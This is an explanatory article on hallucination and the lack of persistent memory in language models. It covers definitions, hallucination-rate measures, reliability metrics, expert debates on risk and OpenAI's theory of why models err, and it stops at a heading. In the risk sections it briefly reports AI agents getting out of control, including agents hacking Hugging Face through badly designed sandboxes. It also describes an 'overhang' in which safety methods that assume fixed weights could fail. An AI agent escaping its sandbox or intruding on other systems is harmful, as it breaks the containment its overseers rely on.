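# Hallucination and the lack of persistent memory in language models: limits on reliability and what they mean for risk

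## What hallucination and the lack of persistent memory are

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The models have two well-known weaknesses. The first is hallucination, which is when a model states something false in the same fluent, confident prose it uses for true statements. The second is the lack of persistent memory. Using a model does not change it, so the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, although the software around it may save notes.

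### From training to use

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to produce the next piece of text from the text so far. To set the weights, developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), then begin pretraining. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. The first predictions are random words, but they improve over a huge number of repetitions. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model does not keep copies of its training sentences. It retains the adjusted weights, though large models do memorise some passages.

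In explaining where errors come from, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that models are pretrained only on examples of fluent language, with no labels that mark statements as true or false.

After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but not at being an assistant. Developers use post-training to make it a good assistant. They usually train it on sample instructions with good answers, then adjust its weights further using scores. Some scores come from people who pick the better of two answers, and others from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

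After training, the weights stop changing. The software developer Simon Willison explains that the model file is fixed once a server has loaded it, and that every server runs the same file. Many providers' terms let them use conversations to improve their models, so a correction typed today could in principle affect a later version, but the user cannot count on it. More frequent updates are mathematically possible, but the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes changing the weights often, or differently for each user, as expensive and technically difficult. An older worry is that training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, although the essay finds this problem much smaller in large pretrained models.

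### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a real date in the requested format, and nothing in the wording marked it as a guess.

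The right response would have been to abstain, that is, to decline to answer or say "I don't know". A model can abstain at the right moments only if it has some usable signal of its own uncertainty. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. Such a model still makes mistakes, but a user can tell which answers need checking.

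Hallucinations can be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or a document that the user supplied. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the word was in the prompt. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the world, or what the model had the chance to learn in training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the example of a model describing the unique collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

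A statement can pass one of these comparisons and fail the other. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a user supplies a document that wrongly places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where the document says they took place. The model answers "Paris", which is factually correct but still a hallucination because it lacks grounding, meaning support in a source that the model was given or cites. The answer "Cape Town" would have been grounded, although it is false as a statement about the world.

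Researchers disagree about whether outdated answers count as hallucinations. Suppose a model whose training data ended in September 2023 says, a year later, that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. Bang and colleagues call this a factual error but not a hallucination, since the answer agrees with what the model learned. Kalai and colleagues use a wider definition that includes any plausible falsehood. The narrow definition helps developers choose a remedy, because newer documents would fix the Olympics answer, whereas the model should abstain on the bookshop question. The wider definition is more useful to someone acting on the answer, because an outdated fact stated with confidence misleads them as much as an invented one.

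Errors also differ in whether they repeat. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* focuses on answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions were identical. Asking again can expose this kind of error, as it did with the three birthdays, but not a common misconception that the model learned from its training data and gives every time.

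Some researchers object to the word "hallucination" because models perceive nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, and de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with false details without intending to deceive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews alternatives including "AI mirage", which attributes the illusion to the user rather than the machine, and "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

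A hallucination rate is the share of some set of outputs that are hallucinated, and the choice of set can change the figure a great deal. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions. One model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Three different hallucination rates follow from the same answers:

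| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

The first row follows OpenAI's own usage. The second suits a user who wants to know how far to trust an answer the model has given, and the third shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer. A rate is therefore of little use to a reader who doesn't know which set of questions it covers. Accuracy alone is even less useful here, since the model with almost three times as many wrong answers scores slightly higher.

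### Where information can sit

A system built on a language model can hold information in its weights, in its context window or in external memory. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls these parametric, working and explicit external memory.

The weights store what the model learned in training, including grammar, programming languages and many facts about the world. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the weights as the layer with the most stable recall and the hardest to change, because changing them requires more training.

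The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. It holds the user's question, any attached documents, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A chat program normally sends the earlier messages back to the model along with each new one, which is why the model can refer to them. Some windows now hold a million or more tokens (words or pieces of words). Hou and colleagues say that how well a model uses a passage in a long text depends on where the passage appears. When a task is about to fill the window, many systems use compaction, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary. Whatever the summary leaves out is no longer in the context window.

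External memory consists of notes, files or databases outside the model, which software reads back into the context window when they seem relevant. Commercial "memory" features work this way. For example, when a user mentions being vegetarian, the software saves a note. If the user asks for a dinner recipe three weeks later, the software puts the note into the context window with the question, and the model produces a recipe without meat. The model's weights don't change between the two conversations. If the user deletes the note, the next recipe may well contain meat.

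Persistent memory is information or skill that a system keeps and can use across separate sessions. Most chat platforms now have some form of it, such as stored notes, so it is no longer accurate to say that AI products forget everything between conversations. However, the model itself still lacks durable learning. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) caution against mistaking a long context window or a search tool for memory. Reliable long-term memory requires decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts between entries and what to delete.

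The broader goal is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, whether in the weights or by other means. It matters most for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal, because an agent that does the same job every week has the most to gain from earlier weeks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes an agent after *n* rounds of learning by its model weights θₙ and a persistent state sₙ, which covers the notes, saved skills and other information in the software around the model. Continual learning uses the record of what the agent did, and the feedback on it, to update θₙ, sₙ or both. Today's memory features update only sₙ. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines more ambitious systems that rewrite their own instructions, notes and even controlling code, but still keep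 the weights frozen. How far such methods can substitute for learning in the weights is disputed.

### Reliability as distinct from capability

Capability is whether a system can succeed at a task at all. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes to the task. A system can be capable of a task but unreliable at it, and ordinary test scores tend not to show this.

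Two agents that each succeed in 60% of repeated attempts at ten tasks can differ in consistency. Agent A might complete the same six tasks every time and never complete the other four, while agent B completes each task in 60% of its attempts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that distinguishes them. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the estimated success rate on a task over repeated runs. Agent A scores 1, the maximum, and agent B scores 0.04. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, so the measure is meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure. Still, a manager could give agent A the six tasks it completes and keep the other four for a person, whereas there is no safe way to divide the work with agent B because it sometimes fails at each task.

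The gap widens with repetition. If agent B's attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of completing a given task at least once in five tries, which is enough for a demonstration, but only an 8% chance of completing it all five times, which is what a payroll department needs.

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness to changes such as a reworded instruction, predictability (which includes calibration), and a limit on how much damage a failure does. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a general-assistant test and a simulated customer-service test. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service test and hardly any on the general-assistant test. The study used only two tests, and developers have released stronger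 models since, but it shows that accuracy can rise without an equal rise in reliability.

### How the two limits meet

Suppose the person in the birthday example types in the correct date. The correction stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation, and the model can use it, but does not always do so. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), which presents a questionnaire for users of language models, cites an analysis of app-store reviews in which failure to correct errors on request was a recurring complaint. When the conversation ends, the correction is lost unless the software has saved a note. The next conversation starts with the same weights and so the same tendency to err. Even a saved note normally helps only the user who made the correction.

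Losing information can also cause hallucinations. An agent might start the day with a client's account number in its context window, then lose it when a compaction step leaves it out of the summary. Hours later, the agent has to enter the number in a form. As with the unknown birthday, the model has a gap to fill and a format to match, so it may make up a number of the right length. A calibrated model would stop and ask for the number or go back to the original file, and the loss would delay the work by a few seconds.

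External memory can compound an agent's errors. If an agent saves a false statement in its notes, the software later returns it to the context window as if it were established, and the agent's next steps build on it. Hou and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop and count it among the hardest problems for agents on long tasks. Grounding answers in the notes does not prevent this, because the notes themselves are wrong.

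## Four views of what these limits mean for risk

Most people who work on AI accept that language models hallucinate and that ordinary use leaves their weights unchanged, but they disagree about how worrying this is. Some critics think the two limits are inherent in how language models work, so fears of superintelligence are premature and the harm that models do now deserves more attention. Other writers think the limits mainly slow useful deployment. Many developers treat them as engineering problems on which they are already making progress. Some safety researchers warn that the limits give no lasting protection, because they could disappear quickly and because people already hand power to systems that make mistakes.

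Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. One person can hold more than one of the four views. The critic Gary Marcus, for instance, thinks that hallucination is inherent to language models and that it makes them dangerous.

### Flaws in the design of language models

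Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and was later Meta's chief AI scientist. His case against language models, as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records it from March 2024, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligent behaviour takes at least four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.
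2. Language models lack these abilities or have them only in a primitive form.
3. Training on more text will not supply them, because language carries too little information about the world.
4. Language models are therefore useful, but they are not a path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun supports the third premise by comparing the data that models and children take in. A large model of that time learned from about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much as the model. Fridman objected that text is already highly compressed. The objection has some force, since an hour of staring at a wall supplies more raw bytes than a physics textbook.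 LeCun replied that much of what people know never passes through words. For example, people can picture a water bottle turning on its side, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A machine with such a model can plan by trying out actions in it and choosing the one with the best predicted result. A language model instead produces one token after another, which LeCun compares to a distracted person answering an easy question without thinking. He argues separately that small errors compound over a long output.

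By 2026 LeCun was applying the same reasoning to agents. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that almost no current agents can predict the results of their own actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". He expected that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models and lists persistent memory as one of four properties it wants in its systems.

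The 2024 premise about memory has held up better than the one about reasoning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who himself doubts that AGI is near, counted reasoning among the supposed bottlenecks that models had already passed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, named continuous learning and better long-term memory among the gaps that remain before AGI. Yet Hassabis also gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade and thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough. Two experts can evidently agree on what is missing and still differ by many years on when it will arrive. Listing the missing parts does not establish that they are hard to build, which LeCun's conclusion depends on.

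LeCun remains unconcerned about extreme risk. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after a run of incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He called such incidents entirely preventable. He said the agents had done what people asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that should keep a program away from outside systems. He also said that heads of AI companies who warn of extinction frighten the public and damage the industry.

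In the 2024 interview, LeCun ranked the concentration of power in a few companies' proprietary systems above every other danger from AI. His remarks of April and October 2026 are consistent if engineers can reliably contain agents that don't foresee the results of their actions. The weaknesses of language models don't show that engineers can do this, because it depends on security practice.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, shares LeCun's diagnosis but is far more alarmed. His May 2025 essay *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* starts with an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer. The biography correctly said that Shearer played the bassist in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it got the character's name wrong and called Shearer British, although he comes from Los Angeles. Marcus argues that a model learns which words tend to occur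 near one another. Words for actors and comedians often occur near "British", so "British actor" is a likely continuation even where it is false. In his view, the model has no database to consult and no world model, and it understands its own output too shallowly to check the facts. Marcus concludes that language models may never be able to check facts reliably on their own.

That account explains why the errors look plausible. It is less convincing as proof that they must continue, because a model can learn when to say "I don't know" without fully understanding the world. Marcus also does not rule out a language model that works with other components, such as a proper database.

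Marcus bases his conclusions about risk on the unreliability of language models. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, he uses the term "mediocre AI" for software that is unreliable but widely used, with access to other systems. He argues that a system's power, which in practice means its access, matters more than its intelligence, since a fool with the nuclear codes could do more damage than a genius without them. He points to a startup that had just raised $350 million to connect language models to almost any software tool, despite their tendency to hallucinate.

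By September 2026, Marcus wanted a boycott, which he argued for in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He puts the chance of human extinction low, because people are numerous, varied and spread across the planet, and would fight back. He puts the chance of a dystopia high, and names AI-designed pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He stresses that the trouble with current machines is their unreliability, not their intelligence, and that they don't deserve the power people give them. He would pause the building, or at least the deployment, of AI that nobody can make dependably follow human values and instructions, until developers can ensure reliability. Most of this diagnosis dates from 2023, when he testified to the US Senate and was hopeful that government would act, but by 2026 he had lost faith that it would.

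Marcus would rather build on deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. He observes that no search engine or route planner has ever broken out of a sandbox on its own. But nobody gave a route planner the tools to do so, and by his own argument in a 2023 essay, that difference in access could explain the difference in behaviour. Determinism would also make a system's behaviour repeatable without making it correct, since a program can give the same wrong answer every time.

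The claim that present harm matters most also needs qualifying. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, lists fake pornography made without consent, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of computer hacks, and says it is not hard to argue that the technology has been a net loss to society. Most of these harms come from people misusing models that work well enough for the purpose. They are reasons to take present harm seriously, but better factual accuracy would do little to prevent them.

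Marcus does not think AGI is impossible. In 2023 he called language models a dress rehearsal for future machine intelligence that might be harder to control, and he repeated the phrase in late 2025, as Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported. In November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allowed that there is an argument that things are improving, but he doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing.

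### A brake on useful deployment

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still transform the world, as both of those did. They contrast this view with one that treats AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

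Their central premise is that a new technology must pass through several stages before it changes society, and that each takes time. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, like the essay, illustrate the stages with software. Researchers develop a capability, here language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then use the product to make simple apps for themselves. People and organisations adapt only later, perhaps to a world where everybody has custom software.

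Hallucination and weak memory mainly make it harder to turn a capability into a product, because customers need a product to work every time. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the reliability study with Rabanser and others, want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) account of the study.

But their forecast of gradual change does not depend on these limits lasting. Even if models stopped hallucinating, a hospital would still have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the pair described their thesis as a causal framework for how AI affects society. They called it a very weak claim that many readers already accept without noticing. They also rejected scenarios of "fast takeoff", in which AI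 goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). He now thinks people should take that prospect seriously, but he still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

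In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November whose tasks include gathering evidence on self-improvement. They call advanced AI transformative but expect slow human and organisational change to hold it back more than any lack of capability. They regard alignment as one defence among many, and they most want to strengthen resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. Their view has changed in emphasis, but the change matters for risk because a forecast with an exception for self-improvement is less reassuring to someone who thinks self-improvement is likely.

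Patel agrees that AI has been slow to change most workplaces but gives almost the opposite reason. His complaint came from spending over a hundred hours building small tools on language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. A human assistant who started at that level would improve with feedback, but the model did not, because he had no way to teach it anything lasting.

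Patel connects this to the behaviour of the AI companies, which pay for large numbers of practice environments where a model learns by trial and error to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes most of this expensive preparation pointless, or they will not, and AGI is not imminent. He grants that it makes sense to teach every model common tools once, but most jobs also depend on a lot of local knowledge that no developer can supply in advance. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was an easy image-recognition problem. Patel replies that nobody will build a custom training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a new colleague would learn such things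 on the job.

Patel dismisses the idea that new technology always spreads slowly as "cope", a comforting excuse for what models cannot do. He borrows a question from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away. Patel argues that an AI system as capable as a person should fit in even faster, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. The comparison is strong, but Patel overlooks that a new employee joins an organisation whose contracts, supervision and liability rules already suit people, and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks lie in those arrangements.

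The two sides therefore make different predictions about a system that learns on the job. Patel expects companies to adopt it very quickly. He thinks the larger effect would come from copying, because many copies could work in different jobs and merge what they learn into one model, which no human workforce can do. He describes himself as moderately pessimistic about the short term and explosively optimistic about the long term.

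Even so, Patel expects the change to be gradual. He thinks companies will release early, partial forms of continual learning, and that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. Rivals would copy each advance, and the thousandth AI consultant would learn fewer new things than the first. He puts AGI one or two decades away.

A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* disputes its timetable, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. The commenter argues that today's models do not need to learn like people to help invent systems that do. If they can write nearly all the code and suggest good experiments, five to fifteen years of remaining work might shrink to between one and three. Patel had anticipated this argument and thought it implausible that a machine without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed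 to solve for decades. His doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because a research tool does not need to have the ability it helps create.

### Engineering problems that are yielding

Developers tend to be more optimistic, partly because they think they know why the failures happen. OpenAI argues that models hallucinate because the usual tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. It proposes changing how the main benchmarks award points. If OpenAI is right, hallucination is largely a behavior that developers have trained into their models and could train out.

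The two OpenAI models compared earlier give this some support, because the newer one guessed much less and was almost as accurate. But the comparison doesn't show that a model can learn to abstain only when it should. Users who get "I don't know" half the time may also switch to another product.

Some at Anthropic are similarly confident about memory. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He gave no details in that remark, so outsiders had little to assess. Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, went further and predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The prediction is hard to judge, even with the year almost over. Products retain much more information than they did,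 but their memory features still don't change the model's weights, and Patel and his critics disagree about whether that counts as satisfying.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote the fullest reply to Patel in his newsletter, Interconnects, in 2025. He thinks Patel's initial mistake is asking AI to resemble a human worker. In his view, AI developers do not need to copy how people learn, just as aircraft designers did not need to copy birds. He says language models will never learn continually as humans do, but systems built from them still will learn continually.

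Lambert's positive case begins with the ability of models to pick up a pattern from material in the context window. Newer models are better at this and their windows are growing, but they lack the material. Almost nobody has put everything relevant to their job into a form that a model can read. Lambert admits that he had never tried it with his own newsletter, although the whole archive, at an estimated 500,000 tokens, would fit into some existing windows. He argues that if a model had that context, good retrieval and enough computing power to work through it, the result should be indistinguishable from continual learning. He therefore calls continual learning a "systems problem" rather than a learning problem. He expected better management of context in 2026, and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

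This argument is strongest for work like Lambert's, where the relevant experience is already in writing. An editor's past articles and their readership figures can go into a context window. The argument applies less easily to the macrophage example, because the biologist's skill may never have been written down. Lambert accepts that this kind of continual learning may not produce what industry leaders call superintelligence, and that new skills such as original biological research will still need further training. He and Patel disagree partly about whether that matters. Lambert thinks today's models are already a form of AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes, likewise holds that models stuck at about their present level without continual learning could still transform society.

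Researchers who specialise in continual learning are more cautious. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a much-praised Google design probably just made a model forget a little less. He said human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and absorb the lesson without overwriting older ones, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

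Lambert is optimistic about the engineering but not about the results. His first reaction to Patel's essay was that society is not ready for systems that keep learning from each user. Such a product, owned by a company that profits from users' attention, reminds him of social media feeds. Given the path companies are now on, he would rather they did not offer it to the general public.

### No lasting protection

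If the engineers are right, relying on these limits for safety is risky. Some alignment researchers call this situation a continual learning overhang. In an overhang, one missing part holds back a large amount of ability, and adding that part releases much of that ability at once.

On this view, language models already have weights that hold more facts than any person could learn and context windows that can take in hundreds of pages at a time, but they can't transfer what they learn in the window to the weights. They are usually compared to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but form no new memories, so they depend on notebooks to get through the day. Unlike a patient who recovered, a model that gained the ability to form lasting memories would start with more knowledge than any human has and could apply what it learned in a vast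 number of conversations at once. If methods for learning in the weights work at full scale and no other large obstacle appears, AGI may therefore be closer than the current forgetfulness of models suggests. Safety methods that assume fixed weights might then fail when people most needed them.

The evidence that the missing part is near is suggestive at best. Transformer describes two designs published by Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning gives a model some layers that update quickly and others that change slowly, so that new learning does not erase old learning. The experimental models had about a billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Nested Learning was far from useful beyond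 toy tasks, and its lead author doubted that it would be enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful and estimated that the field was three to five big papers from a solution.

Running separate weights for each user would also be expensive. Large companies might still pay for a model that had learned their code and internal documents, so such systems could first become widely used in business.

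Patel offers the best available reply to the overhang argument from someone who also thinks continual learning is decisive. He expects a series of partial advances, much as models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt improved over years. If the overhang shrank gradually, regulators and safety researchers would have time to see what was happening. But nobody knows how much continual learning is enough to matter, and a modest version might have large effects in a system that is already strong. The overhang argument justifies preparing for a sudden change if it shows that one is a serious possibility. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whom Marcus quotes, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. If that is right, researchers still need the time that remains before these limits disappear.

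The fourth view's other reason for denying that the limits protect anyone applies even if the limits remain. An unreliable agent can do little harm while it only answers questions, but people are giving agents email accounts, access to company systems and the power to spend money. This argument borrows directly from Marcus, who wrote about access in 2023. LeCun blames the sandboxes for the Hugging Face incident and Marcus blames the technology, but on either explanation the agents' remaining weaknesses did not stop them from breaking into another company.

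Together, the two arguments seem to leave danger either way. If the limits are overcome, AI becomes far more powerful, and if they remain, people depend on machines that make unpredictable mistakes. Both dangers could be avoided if reliability improves before, or along with, the ability to learn, because an agent that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could stop and ask a person. OpenAI's work on abstention is an attempt at this. The danger depends a good deal on which limit is overcome first, and few of the writers discussed here say much about that.

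### The factual questions that divide them

1. Can developers eliminate hallucination? Marcus doubts that language models alone can ever check themselves reliably, while OpenAI blames incentives that developers can change.
2. How often do models hallucinate now, and is the rate falling fast enough to change the argument?
3. Can notes and retrieval replace learning from experience? Lambert expects the results to be indistinguishable, and Patel thinks that too much of any job would be lost.
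4. Do small errors add up to failure on long tasks, as LeCun argues, or can agents catch and correct them?
5. How much harm do false answers and lost context do in everyday use, apart from the harm that people do with models that work?
6. Have the limits slowed deployment? Patel blames missing abilities for slow adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the pace at which people and organisations change.
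7. Do the limits make severe AI risks smaller or larger, and would any protection they give outlast the next advance in memory?

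## Can hallucination be eliminated?

Hallucination can be trivially eliminated by a system that replies "I don't know" to every question. The dispute is about whether a model can avoid falsehoods and still be useful. OpenAI's researchers think models can come much closer to doing both than they have so far, because a model can learn to abstain when it is unsure. Other researchers have published proofs that every language model must hallucinate, and some argue that a model cannot tell what it knows.

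*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of the OpenAI theory. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April and revises the September 2025 preprint that contained the birthday example. It traces hallucination to pretraining, which creates a statistical pressure towards errors, and to the tests developers use afterwards, which reward guessing.

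### Why pretraining produces errors

The theory starts by comparing writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that reliably writes valid statements must in effect reject invalid ones. If nothing in the training data lets a model judge statements on some topic, it will also make errors when it writes about that topic.

To make this precise, the authors take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. They assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then imagine an exam called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from *E*. The language model sits the exam by a simple rule: it marks a text as valid if the probability that it would write that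 text is above 1/|*E*|. For any model, the following then holds:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that the model marks an exam item wrongly.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the 1/|*E*| threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

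The proof has separate cases for the two ways to fail an exam item. In the first, the model marks an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the exam, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice its share of the exam. In the second, the model marks some valid texts as errors. Say these texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the exam. If δ is zero, texts below the threshold also make up 30% of the model's own output. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

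A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data and the model cannot abstain. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it marks them all as errors. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound then requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can pass the spelling exam, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero.

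The bound is informative only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises training loss. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling that probability up would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum cannot have this error. OpenAI's preprint reproduces charts in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

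A model can therefore avoid the bound by being miscalibrated in this sense. Suppose the training text gives a birthday 70% of the time and "I don't know" 30% of the time. A model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.7, which cancels the rest of the bound, and it makes no errors. This kind of calibration concerns how often a model writes things, which is separate from whether its confident answers are usually right, the kind users care about. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-aligned model should therefore be poorly calibrated in their technical sense.

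Their best-known result concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A fact is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the share of the *N* training examples that are singletons. In a simplified setting where each question has one randomly chosen answer, any training method will, with a probability of at least 99%, produce a model for which

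err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, or 364 for a birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining) should therefore err on at least about 20% of such facts. The smaller terms are not always negligible. With 100 million training examples they lower the guaranteed figure to about 18%, and with one million to under 8%.

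The singleton rate here estimates how much is missing from the training text. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new ones. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others don't appear at all, and the unavoidable errors fall on those. The model may well get a birthday that appears only once right if it has memorised it.

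The 20% figure shouldn't be generalized to all knowledge. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that the first version of this bound (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) assumes a model has no reliable signal to separate facts from falsehoods outside the texts it has observed. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays. An actor's nationality is easier to guess from context, although such guesses also go wrong, as the Harry Shearer biography shows.

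Few publications should be singletons, because authors publicise their work and most titles appear many times in training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. They also attribute miscounting the letters in "DEEPSEEK" to a limitation of the model, which receives the word in chunks ("D", "EEP", "SEE", "K"). DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Developers can therefore remove some hallucinations by building better models or adding tools, regardless of how models are graded.

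### Why guessing survives later training

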